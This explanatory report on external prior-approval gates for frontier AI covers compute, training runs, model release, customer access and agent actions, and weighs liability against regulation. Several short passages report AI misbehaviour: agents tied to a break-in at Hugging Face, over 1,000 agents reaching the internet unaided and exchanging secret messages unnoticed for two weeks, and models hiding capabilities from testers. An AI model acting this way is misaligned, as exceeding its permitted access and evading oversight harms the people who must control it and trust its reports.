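# Outside approval for powerful AI: gating compute, model releases and agent actions

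## What an external gate is and where one can be placed

An external gate is a point where an operation cannot start until an authority outside the operator's control has allowed it. The operator is the company, person or AI system that would carry out the operation, and the gatekeeper is the body that gives or refuses permission. In most countries, for example, a company may not sell a new drug until the medicines regulator has approved it. Such a rule is a form of prior approval, which forbids an activity until someone permits it, whereas liability and penalties apply only afterwards.

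External gates for artificial intelligence (AI) are still mostly proposals. Supporters want them for operations whose harm would be large and hard to undo. Critics expect them to protect incumbents, concentrate power and fall under the influence of the companies they check. The dispute has had a real case to draw on since 12 June 2026. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, an advocacy think tank critical of the administration, recounts that the US Commerce Department applied export controls that day to two models from the AI company Anthropic, and the public lost access to both.

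### Basic terms

An AI model is a computer program that turns inputs, such as a typed question, into outputs, such as text or code. Its behaviour depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines training as the process in which a model learns from data through repeated small adjustments to its weights. Inference happens after training, when the finished model produces an output for a user. One inference costs little, but a popular product needs billions of them.

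Compute is the processing power that training and inference consume. It usually comes from specialised chips in data centres, mainly graphics processing units (GPUs). The unit of compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and the size of a training run is its total FLOP. In October 2023 President Biden ordered US companies to notify the government of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and to report any computing cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second. A cluster at that threshold, running at full capacity, would take about eleven and a half days to perform 10²⁶ operations. The order created no gate, because companies had to notify the government but did not have to wait for permission. President Trump later repealed it.

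A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability available at the time, so the label passes to new models every few months. An agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools with little step-by-step human direction. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents from earlier generative models by their ability to act, with direct effects on the systems they connect to. For example, an agent can send a payment instruction that a chatbot could only draft for a person to send.

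### How to tell a gate from something that resembles one

Many safeguards look like gates, and the most explicit test for telling which ones are comes from Felix B. (2026), *External Admission Boundary for Pre-Execution AI Action Control*. It has little authority because it is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet. The Task Force does not endorse such drafts or give them any formal standing in its standards process, according to its standard notice, printed for example on Wicinski (2023), *Domain Boundaries 2.0 Problem Statement*. The draft has a single independent author, dates from 16 May 2026 and expired on 17 November. The author also has an interest in the idea, since the website given as a contact address belongs to AI Admissibility, a commercial product built on it. The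 draft is still useful because its questions are clear and anyone can apply them.

B. sets six requirements, all of which a control must meet:

1. The action cannot begin without a decision to allow it.
2. That decision comes from outside the operator's "trust domain", roughly everything the operator runs or can alter.
3. A refusal, a timeout, missing evidence, an invalid reply or an unreachable gatekeeper stops the action.
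4. The operator cannot approve, bypass, overwrite or forge its own permission.
5. The decision exists before the action and applies to the very action that follows.
6. Someone checking can tell permitted actions from unpermitted ones.

The third requirement is to fail closed, which means stopping the operation when the gatekeeper refuses, doesn't respond or can't be reached. A control that lets the operation continue in those cases fails open, and an operator could defeat it just by cutting the connection. The drawback of failing closed is that an outage at the gatekeeper also stops legitimate work. The fifth requirement prevents a swap, in which an operator gets permission for a $100 payment and uses it for a $100,000 payment.

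The draft then turns the requirements into five questions. The first two are whether the operation can proceed without an external decision to allow it, and whether the operator can approve, bypass, overwrite or issue its own permission. A yes to either makes the control a "surrogate boundary", B.'s term for something that only looks like a gate. The third is whether the record of the decision exists beforehand. B. attaches no verdict to this question, though a no would plainly breach the fifth requirement. The fourth is whether refusal and silence fail closed; if they don't, the control is fail-open. The last is whether final authority lies outside the operator's trust domain. If it doesn't, the control may be useful as policy or evidence but is not an external gate.

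Suppose a company lets an agent pay its suppliers. Before each payment, a second program, also run by the company, compares the amount with a spending limit and signs an approval. The system approves payments in advance and may well fail closed. However strong the cryptography behind the signature, though, this is a surrogate for an external gate, because no outsider decides anything and an engineer (or an agent with enough access) could raise the limit or skip the check.

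Now suppose the agent can only send a request to the company's bank, and only the bank can release the money, under rules the company cannot change. That is an external gate, provided the bank also holds payments when its own checking system is down. If it lets them through during an outage, the arrangement fails the fourth question. The bank also controls only its own accounts, so a company with a second account elsewhere could bypass the gate. And the test shows who holds the authority but not whether they use it well, so a bank that approved every request after a glance would pass.

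The same questions rule out the other controls that resemble an external gate. An internal policy binds a company only as long as the company chooses. Monitoring and audit logs may reveal a forbidden action, but only once it is under way or finished. A developer's own safety review can delay a launch, sometimes for months, but the reviewers work for the people who want to launch and who can overrule them. Outsiders may well control an emergency stop, but it interrupts an operation that has already begun without permission. That is soon enough for some operations, but too late for the publication of a model's weights, because people will already have copied them.

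### Why compute attracts regulators

A gatekeeper needs something it can withhold. Ideas, data and finished models can be copied almost for free, but chips can't. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) uses this difference to make the standard case for governing AI through compute, and names four properties of compute that support it.

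Compute is detectable because large clusters need large buildings, cooling and electricity. Earlier big AI supercomputers drew dozens of megawatts. The research group Epoch AI, in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), estimates that the largest site it tracked in November 2026, at New Carlisle, had about 1,037 megawatts of computing hardware. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch finds sites through satellite images, permits and company announcements. Sites below 100 megawatts are harder to find, and their combined capacity can be large. A picture of a building also doesn't show what is running inside it, which may be one training run or thousands of unrelated jobs.

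Compute is excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, most crudely by unplugging it. It is also measurable. An inspector can count chips, look up their speed and calculate how much training they could support in a month, but nobody has a comparable measure of a research team's talent. However, compute measures the effort that goes into a model, and Sastry and colleagues accept that training compute is only a rough proxy for what the model can do.

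The fourth property is concentration, which means a gate needs to cover only a few companies. TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips, according to *Verification of Frontier AI*, a June 2025 brief from the UN Scientific Advisory Board. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the compute that Epoch AI could track at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

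A gatekeeper has far more leverage over training than over anything that comes later. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run, and the weights of the top open models come to about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Barnett, who wants governments to keep the option of restraining AI development, also collects estimates of how fast better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability, which range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. A model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take about 3.3 × 10²⁵ a year from now at the low end of that range and about 1.7 × 10²⁴ at the high end. The range is too wide to say with confidence how long a gate based on a fixed amount of compute would stay useful, but even the slowest estimate implies that it would not be long.

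### From chip sale to agent action

There are at least seven points between the sale of a chip and an agent's action where an outside party could refuse approval. The early points involve a few decisions with sweeping effects, while the later ones involve many decisions, each about something small.

**Chip sale.** The government of an exporting country can block a sale. The United States already does this by requiring licences to sell advanced chips to certain destinations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) ranks these controls as the hardware measure furthest along in practice. Refusing a licence stops a delivery but does not affect chips the buyer already owns, and some chips reach forbidden buyers through third countries. Proposals to build the permission into the chip itself are meant to address that weakness.

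**Data centre.** A new site needs building permits and a power supply, so a local authority or a grid operator can block it, usually for reasons unrelated to AI safety. The cloud company that rents out the machines is a more promising gatekeeper. Epoch AI found in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. Any of these companies could withhold capacity, though it would lose a very large customer. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory belong to companies that own the chips, so a refusal there would be one department turning down another, which fails B.'s last question.

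**Training run.** A state could require a licence for any run above a set number of FLOP. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a version in which a developer notifies its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the cloud provider checks for that notification before granting large-scale compute. Notification alone would stop only developers who failed to notify. If a licence were also required, someone would judge the run itself, and a refusal would prevent the model from being created, which no later gate can do. However, developers could stay under a threshold by, for example, improving an existing model with a smaller run or training a small model to imitate a large one.

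**Internal use.** After training, companies commonly use a new model in-house for weeks or months before releasing it, and almost nobody outside the company can block this use. California's SB 53, as quoted by the safety organisation Apollo Research, requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use, but the developers do the assessing themselves. A model can do damage before its release. OpenAI's own researchers traced a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to agents working on tests of an unreleased model, according to Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*. A refusal at this stage would keep a finished model switched off, or confined to testing, inside the company that built it.

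**Release.** A government reviewer could hold a model back from the public. The US framework of August 2026 lets developers submit a model for review for up to 30 days before release. Nolan reports that staff access would be limited during the review, so the check would also affect internal use. Submission is voluntary, and the presidential order behind the framework expressly disclaims mandatory licensing. Even so, Axios reported in *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic both got the government's go-ahead before widely releasing their latest models. A check before release matters most for open-weight models, because anyone may download the weights and those copies can't be recalled. By Nolan's account, the framework appears to leave those models out.

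**Customer access.** If a model stays on the developer's servers, or on rented ones, users reach it only through a connection that the developer can close. An outside authority can therefore order the developer to close access or limit it to approved customers. The June export controls closed access to Anthropic's two models. They cut off people who were already using the models, and acted as a gate only for those who had not yet gained access. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners before anyone else. An authority can also refuse access to just one customer or one country.

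**Agent action.** The last possible gatekeeper is whoever controls what an agent needs, such as the bank that holds the money, the laboratory that would synthesise the DNA, or the company whose database the agent is trying to change. A refusal stops only that one act, and the agent can try elsewhere. But the bank does not have to know which model sent the request, so its check works just as well on a downloaded model that no government ever reviewed.

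## Deciding whether prior approval is justified

Most dangerous activities need no permission. Instead, the law makes whoever causes an accident pay for the harm afterward, and the prospect of paying gives people a reason to be careful. Anyone who wants prior approval for AI has to explain why liability would not be enough.

The usual starting point is economist Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), which compares liability with safety regulation on four points: whether the authority or the private party knows more about the risk, whether the party could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

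### Shavell's conditions applied to frontier AI

*Liability for accidents* (Shavell, 2008), a later survey, explains the appeal of liability with a small model. An injurer spends x on care, and an accident that causes harm h happens with probability p(x), which falls as x rises. The social goal is to minimize the total of precaution and expected harm, x + p(x)h. Under strict liability the injurer pays h after every accident, however careful he was, so his own expected cost is also x + p(x)h. He therefore chooses the level of care that minimizes this total, and no official has to work out what that level is.

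This is a real advantage when the injurer knows the risk better than any official, and AI developers usually do. They built the models, hold the test results and employ many of the specialists. Dean W. Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote in June 2026 in *What Should Be Done*, on his site Hyperdimensional, that nobody he knew in the Trump administration had any frontier AI experience. Senior officials had recently fired a new head of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's civilian AI testing body, within days of his hiring. (Ball disclosed that he was about to join OpenAI.)

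Developers also miss dangers. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders says in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (2026) that more than 1,000 OpenAI agents got onto the internet on their own and sent each other tens of thousands of secret messages, and that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. Sanders was promoting a ban and had reason to pick an alarming case, but two weeks is a long time for a company that is supposed to be better informed than the government. Ball accepts that the government knows more about some dangers, such as foreign hackers.

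Ignorance also hampers liability. Courts reserve strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives, and otherwise apply the negligence rule, under which an injurer pays only if he took too little care. A court would then have to decide how much care a frontier developer should take, which nobody has settled. Courts also rarely consider how much of an activity someone undertook, only how carefully he acted, so even careful injurers do too much of it. Shavell mentions research and development as conduct that would be hard to fit into a negligence standard. A developer that tested every model with due care could release models faster than is good for society without ever owing damages.

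Frontier AI does badly on ability to pay, because a disaster could cost far more than the developer has. Suppose a disaster would cost $1 trillion and the developer could pay $100 billion before going bankrupt. A safety measure costing $2 billion would lower the yearly chance of the disaster by half a percentage point. That is worth $5 billion a year to society but only $500 million to the company, so the company doesn't buy it. Some developers belong to companies with stock market values above $1 trillion, but much of that value would vanish after a disaster, and a start-up or a person with a downloaded model has far less to lose. Shavell calls this the judgment-proof problem. His remedies include minimum asset requirements for anyone entering the activity, criminal liability and safety regulation, so the problem does not by itself justify requiring prior approval.

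Lawsuits are also uncertain. If someone used a downloaded model to design a virus, the victims would have to trace the virus to that person and then to the model, and prove that the model made the difference. A break-in by agents on a developer's own servers should be easier to trace, because the company has logs. In theory, courts can correct for injurers who escape liability by awarding damages of h/q, where h is the harm and q is the probability of being held liable. If that probability were one in four, a $1 trillion disaster would call for $4 trillion in damages, but the developer could not pay even $1 trillion.

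Running costs normally favour liability, because a regulator needs a budget every year, while lawsuits cost nothing until harm occurs. When lawsuits do occur, though, Shavell cites estimates that their administrative cost is a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. This condition matters less than the others for frontier AI, because there are few developers and their examiners' salaries would be small compared with the cost of delaying their products.

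So the ability to pay and the likelihood of a suit both favour regulation, knowledge mostly favours leaving decisions to developers, and running costs matter little. For such mixed cases, Shavell advises using both liability and regulation. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), he finds that neither alone reduces risk to the right level, and that using both is generally better. But regulation can mean inspections, safety standards or a tax on expected harm, all of which let the activity go ahead, so a power to refuse permission needs further arguments.

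### Irreversible harm, competition and consent

Dario Amodei makes the best-known recent case for such a power in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He runs Anthropic, whose own models would be subject to it. He previously favoured transparency rules, because in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take or how to test for them. By June 2026 he thought the evidence had changed, chiefly because Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview showed how serious a threat frontier models pose to computer security. He now wants the government to treat frontier models as it treats aircraft, with mandatory testing and a power to block or reverse a release. The power would cover only cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated AI research that speeds up the other three.

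Prior approval differs from an ordinary safety standard because it addresses harms that cannot be reversed. An inspector can order the recall of a faulty car, but nobody can recall copied weights or a virus that is already spreading. Amodei notes that biological risks may be much harder to manage than cyber risks because attackers have a strong advantage over defenders. When a mistake is permanent, an inspection or lawsuit after release comes too late.

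Prior approval also delays a model's release when nobody knows whether it is safe, whereas liability lets the developer release it and find out. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, wants developers to bear the burden of proof. *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress* (2024), which he co-wrote, argues that governments should be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable models, and that developers should have to show that their plans keep the risks acceptable. If a developer replies that current science can't show this, Russell considers that a reason to wait.

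Competition makes it hard for developers to wait voluntarily. A company that delays a model for another month of testing loses customers to a rival that doesn't, and the public still faces the rival's model. Each company might accept the delay if all the others had to accept it too, and a gate, unlike a voluntary promise, can ensure that they do. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a white paper, concluded that self-regulation was unlikely to be enough. Sanders's office points out that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all once said they would stop or pause if their models outran their safeguards, and accuses them of doing nothing meaningful to back that up. But a national gate removes the competitive pressure only within one country. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that whoever wins superintelligence wins, and many who share his view would see any American delay as helping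 China.

The argument from consent concerns people who never chose the risk. Shavell observes that customers who understand a product's dangers will pay less for it, which gives the seller a reason to make it safer even without liability. Bystanders have no such influence. Someone who has never used a chatbot can still die in an epidemic that a chatbot helped to start, and damages can't compensate the dead. Sanders concludes that the public, not a few companies, must decide. This argument supports some public authority over the risk, but it less clearly supports requiring prior approval, since a legislature could instead use disclosure rules or taxes.

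### Delay, incumbents and the alternatives to a gate

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea that safety should depend on controlling who has powerful models. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they class licensing with other "nonproliferation" policies. They argue that these policies fail because the knowledge needed to build models is widespread and the cost keeps falling, so dangerous capabilities soon appear in models the controls don't cover. They also argue that these policies concentrate the technology in a few companies, which leaves society with more to lose when one of them fails. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which means strengthening the likely targets of attacks, for example by finding and fixing software flaws before criminals do.

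Supporters of prior approval can answer that resilience takes time, and delaying a model gives defenders more of it. Hospitals and power companies cannot patch everything in the week of a release. This reply is weaker if defenders need the new model to find the flaws, and Ball argues that only broad distribution brings the defensive benefits. Limited early access for defenders would partly answer that objection, although someone has to choose who gets it. The reply is stronger for biological attacks, because if attackers have the advantage Amodei describes, better defences may not be available however fast defenders work.

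A related objection is that nobody can learn to make models safe by keeping them off the market. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), an essay written against the white paper, argues that people will not truly understand the impact of advanced AI until they create it, and recommends regulating applications. Ball gives the example of Fable, one of the Anthropic models that the government shut off in June. Fable came with very restrictive safeguards, and large-scale use would have shown Anthropic which ones it could relax without making the model less safe. Learning from use works for faults that appear gradually and do limited damage, but not for a fault that causes a disaster the first time it appears.

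Amodei himself provides some of the best evidence against rigid rules. He reports that when Anthropic wrote fixed safety requirements for its future models, requirements that mattered very little could end up taking 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks were not on the list at all. Such mistakes are harder to fix in law, because a legislature takes years to change rules that a company could rewrite itself. He still concludes that the time for binding rules has come, because the risks are now specific enough to test for. His conclusion depends on the tests measuring the right thing, and his 95% figure is a reason to doubt that they will.

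Delay costs developers money even if their model is eventually approved. According to Ball, developers recover a significant part of a frontier model's training cost in the few months before rivals catch up, so each week of review removes some of the most profitable time. He also complained that in June 2026 nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval. Because there was no standard to meet, he expected every request for general release to be refused. This is a strong objection to how the United States ran its reviews that month, but a weaker one to an approval process with published tests and a deadline. Ball himself says that clear and predictable regulation would be better.

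Gates can also protect the companies that have already passed them. An application costing $20 million would take 0.1% of revenue at a company with sales of $20 billion, but half of revenue at a start-up with sales of $40 million. Amodei would require testing only above a compute threshold, which spares most small firms but not start-ups that have grown large enough to threaten the leaders. Ball worries about more than market share, because he expects that if only a narrow group may use the best models, it will consist of people who already hold economic and political power, including the federal government. Supporters of gates can rightly reply that competition without them also leaves power with a handful of companies, but a gate could leave those companies in place and give them official approval as well.

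Under Ball's alternative, large developers would publish their safety plans, as California and New York already require, and expert private auditors licensed by the government would check that the developers follow them. He wants audits of the whole company because models change constantly and a check at release misses what a developer does with a model internally. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) had made the same case a year earlier in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, arguing that laws should cover large developers, whatever models they make and whatever people use them for. Ball concedes that the auditors would at first check each company against a plan the company wrote, but answers that the leading companies are currently best placed to write good plans.

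How far this differs from a gate depends on what happens to a company that fails its audit. One of Ball's options would require the largest developers to hold a certificate before they may operate at all, which would be an external gate on the company instead of the model. His milder options would make certificates a condition of government contracts or reward them with protection from lawsuits, and a company could operate without one. Ball's earlier proposal, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), offered certified developers protection from liability when customers misuse their models. In Shavell's terms, that replaces one incentive to be careful with another, so it is worthwhile only if auditors are better than courts at making developers careful. Amodei would also let authorised private organisations do the testing, and the two men mainly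 disagree about whether the government should be able to stop a particular model.

### A break-even calculation

The disagreement over prior approval depends heavily on a few numbers. Suppose that without a gate there is a 1% chance each year of an AI disaster costing $1 trillion, and that a gate would reduce that chance by 30%. Its expected benefit is 0.01 × $1 trillion × 0.3, or $3 billion a year. If the gate also delays ten releases a year at a cost of $200 million each, it costs $2 billion a year, leaving a net benefit of $1 billion. But if the chance of disaster without a gate is only 0.3%, the expected benefit falls to $900 million a year, less than half the cost.

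All these figures are invented for illustration. The table below shows where benefit equals cost when one input changes and the others stay the same.

| Input | Example | Break-even | What people dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of disaster | 1% | 0.67% | Whether anyone can estimate it |
| Cost of the disaster | $1 trillion | $667 billion | Whether to count human extinction |
| Share of the risk prevented | 30% | 20% | Reviewers' skill, and models outside the gate |
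| Releases delayed each year | 10 | 15 | Which models need review |
| Cost of each delay | $200 million | $300 million | Length of review, and whose losses count |

The chance of disaster is the least reliable number, because no AI disaster on this scale has happened and there is no record to calculate from. Narayanan and Kapoor have argued that estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy, and much the same applies to a trillion-dollar accident. But a government that decides against this approval requirement is still acting as if the chance were below 0.67%, even if it never estimates it.

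The estimated cost of the disaster can outweigh every other number in the calculation. If the disaster would cost $10 trillion, the gate breaks even when the yearly chance of disaster is 0.067%. People who take the risk of extinction seriously will therefore support almost any gate that works, while people who dismiss that risk will want evidence for each of the smaller numbers.

The share of harm that prior approval would prevent receives less attention than it should. Approval can't prevent harm that bypasses it, such as harm from a foreign or stolen model, or harm during internal testing. The legal power to require a check also doesn't guarantee that the check is possible. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues warn in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* that lawyers propose AI rules that may be technically impossible, while computer scientists propose technical fixes that may be illegal.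 Approval could even increase harm overall if reviews kept a model from defenders while attackers obtained something similar elsewhere.

The $200 million figure for delay equals 30 days of sales for a model that sells about $2.4 billion a year, assuming none of those sales come back. Some would come back, and others would go to a competitor, which hurts the developer but not society as a whole. But sales figures also leave out much of what customers lose, such as when a software flaw stays unfixed for another month. The example also omits the damage from shielding incumbents from competition and from a gatekeeper who abuses its power, and I would not trust any figure for either.

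So far the gate has also been compared with doing nothing, which is not what Ball proposes. Suppose that disclosure and audits would prevent 20% of the risk and cost $300 million a year. They would be worth $1.7 billion a year after costs, against $1 billion for the gate. Moving from audits to the gate would prevent another 10% of the risk, worth $1 billion a year, but would cost an extra $1.7 billion a year. On those numbers the gate is better than no rules but worse than audits. To justify the gate, its supporters have to show how much more harm a power to refuse approval would prevent than well-run audits would.

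### Refusing a whole class of systems

A legislature can also forbid a type of system outright instead of reviewing each case. Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed this in September 2026 in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence in two ways. The first is a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second is a system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) instead describes the first test as beating humans in most domains or tasks, which would exclude a system that only matches them.

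The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and require approval for other advanced AI. It would immediately pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's reporting rule, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its full staff and clear rules. After that, Stan reports, any company building or selling advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Developers would also have to submit plans before development and obtain final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Individuals who broke the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty.

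A flat ban makes sense when a reviewer would refuse nearly every application and one wrong approval could be catastrophic. It also leaves companies no individual approvals to lobby for. But society gives up every benefit of the forbidden systems, including those that would have been safe. With the earlier figures, a ban that prevented 90% of the risk would be worth $9 billion a year, which the lost benefits could easily exceed. The sponsors have a far larger loss in mind. If the loss were $100 trillion, a little less than a year of world output, the same ban would be worth $900 billion a year.

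Officials would still have to decide which systems belong to the class. The bill also bans any system with a "precursor" trait, meaning one that could lead to superintelligence. The listed traits include deceiving humans, helping to design weapons of mass destruction, and being able to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion piece in a libertarian magazine, points out that a single trait is enough for a ban, and that the sponsors say in their press release that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI. On that reading, the bill would outlaw systems that people already use. Casar says the bill would not pause all AI, and he hopes the technology will bring medical breakthroughs, but this does not answer the objection about precursors.

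The bill has supporters inside the industry, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported for the Associated Press that it faces long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress. Some advocates of strong regulation also oppose it. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, repeats his 2023 call to the Senate for an AI agency and accepts that a temporary pause lasting years may be necessary, but he objects that the ban is permanent and binds only the United States.

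## Choosing which operations must ask permission

Every gate needs a trigger, a fact about a model, company or action that determines who must ask permission. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year, according to AGORA's archived copy, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how complicated that is to work out, and whether anyone else can verify the answer. These criteria also help in choosing a trigger, but a gate's trigger must pick out the dangerous operations too, and the triggers that are easiest to apply mostly do this poorly.

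Most triggers in current law require paperwork rather than prior approval. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes the frontier AI laws passed by California, New York and Illinois as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Their definitions still matter because a legislature that wanted to require approval would probably start from them.

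### Training compute

SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A single chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, roughly 40% of the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, would need 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds to perform that many, or about 2.9 million days. A company with 30,000 such chips would need about 96 days, and one with 100,000 would need about 29. The European Union (EU) uses a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, a tenth as many, which 30,000 chips would reach in under ten days.

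A training run of 2.9 million chip-days has to be planned, so developers know early whether they will cross the threshold. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, a law firm's copy of part of the preamble to the EU's AI Act, bases its notification rule on this planning. Because developers allocate compute before training starts, they must notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the Act's threshold. A cloud provider can check the total by counting chips and hours, but it would see only part of a run that a developer split across several providers.

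Training compute is a much worse guide to danger. Michelle Lopes Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* finds no strong technical basis for the compute thresholds in use. No model on the market had reached 10²⁶ operations when Biden's order adopted that threshold in 2023. Grok 3 was the first to pass it, in February 2025, and Maldonado cites Epoch AI's projection that roughly 30 notable models will exceed it by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Many of those will be ordinary products by then.

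The same threshold misses capable models that took little compute to make. Developers make such models mainly by distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a large one. New York's law originally covered distilled models, but amendments in March 2026 removed them. SB 53 counts fine-tuning and other training after the main run, so a developer can't avoid the threshold by moving work to a later stage. But it defines a frontier developer as someone who used, or intends to use, enough compute to meet the threshold, which appears to leave out a company that downloads another developer's frontier model and makes it more dangerous with a little extra training.

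### Spending and revenue

A trigger based on money spares universities and small firms. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and cost more than $100 million to train (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The run in the example above takes about 69 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour it costs $139 million and the bill would have applied, but at $1.40 an hour the same model costs $97 million and would have been exempt. Auditors can check what a developer paid a cloud company, but a developer that owns its chips has no such invoice and has some freedom in deciding how much of their cost to assign to one model.

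SB 53 uses revenue instead, and puts its heaviest duties on frontier developers that took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Accountants can easily verify revenue, but it measures a company's ability to pay for compliance, not the risk from its models. A start-up could raise billions and train a frontier model before selling anything. Revenue is therefore a poor basis for deciding which models need approval, though a reasonable one for setting fees. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* reports a worry that companies will stay just under the compute threshold or restructure to get under the revenue one. SB 53 blocks the simplest restructuring by counting affiliates' revenue too.

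### How thresholds age

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), published by Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. It compares the lowest cost of reaching set scores at different dates on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. At that rate, a score that cost $1 million at the start would cost about $77,000 after one year and $5,900 after two. The cost falls fastest when a score is new, at 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold two years later. Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites work that found costs falling about 3-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 24-fold on another.

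These are prices for running models, so they don't show how quickly the compute needed for training falls. Barnett's range of 3-fold to 60-fold a year is more relevant to training. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10²⁷ FLOP to train today. If the requirement falls 3-fold a year, a developer could train it with less than 10²⁶ FLOP in about two years. If it falls 60-fold a year, that would take about seven months. A fixed threshold therefore misses a growing number of dangerous models, and it also catches more harmless ones as companies keep spending more.

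Cheaper inference also weakens a training-compute threshold. Reasoning models do much of their computing while they answer, as Maldonado points out, so a user can get better results from the same model by letting it work longer, and the threshold doesn't count that computing. Maldonado doesn't measure the gain, which surely differs between tasks. But a developer who stays under the threshold can now buy far more of this computing for the same money than a year ago.

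The advantage that a threshold protects may also be short-lived. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* found that the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less on several measures. By that estimate, a capability that needs a permit this year could run on home computers next year.

Legislators can let officials update the threshold, but officials might not use that power. In the EU, the European Commission has this power. Experts and member governments had already urged it to act when Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April 2026 that it had made no commitment. The threshold in the legal text was still 10²⁵ in late July. One benefit of delay is that companies planning a long training run can rely on the rule staying the same.

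### Measured capability

Testing what a model can do is the most direct approach, and it works on a distilled model as well as a huge one. The EU Act is already based on capability in principle. *Article 51*, on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, classes a model as posing systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities". Using more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model only creates a presumption that it has them. Developers can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold.

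The United States chose a capability test without a compute threshold. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), calls for a classified benchmark of advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides what result makes a model a "covered frontier model", which its developer may then submit for voluntary review. Keeping the benchmark secret makes it harder for developers to tune a model to score just below the line, but it also means that they can't work out alone whether a model qualifies and the public can't check the decision. A hacking benchmark would also miss a model whose only dangerous skill was designing biological viruses.

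Capability tests also have a timing problem, because they need a model to test. By the time tests find a dangerous skill in a finished model, its developer may have been using it for months, and a thief may have copied it. Developers can test partly trained versions, but later training may add the skill. Results can also be too low if testers give the model poor tools or if the model hides what it can do. A low score is therefore weaker evidence that a model lacks a dangerous skill than a high score is that it has one.

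### Inference capacity and single actions

A gate could also apply to the computing power used to run models, so that a company would need permission before giving its agents more than a set amount. This would catch operations that are dangerous because of their scale, such as thousands of AI agents doing research at once, however their developer had trained them. It would not stop someone who needs only one dangerous answer, because a few chips can run a model.

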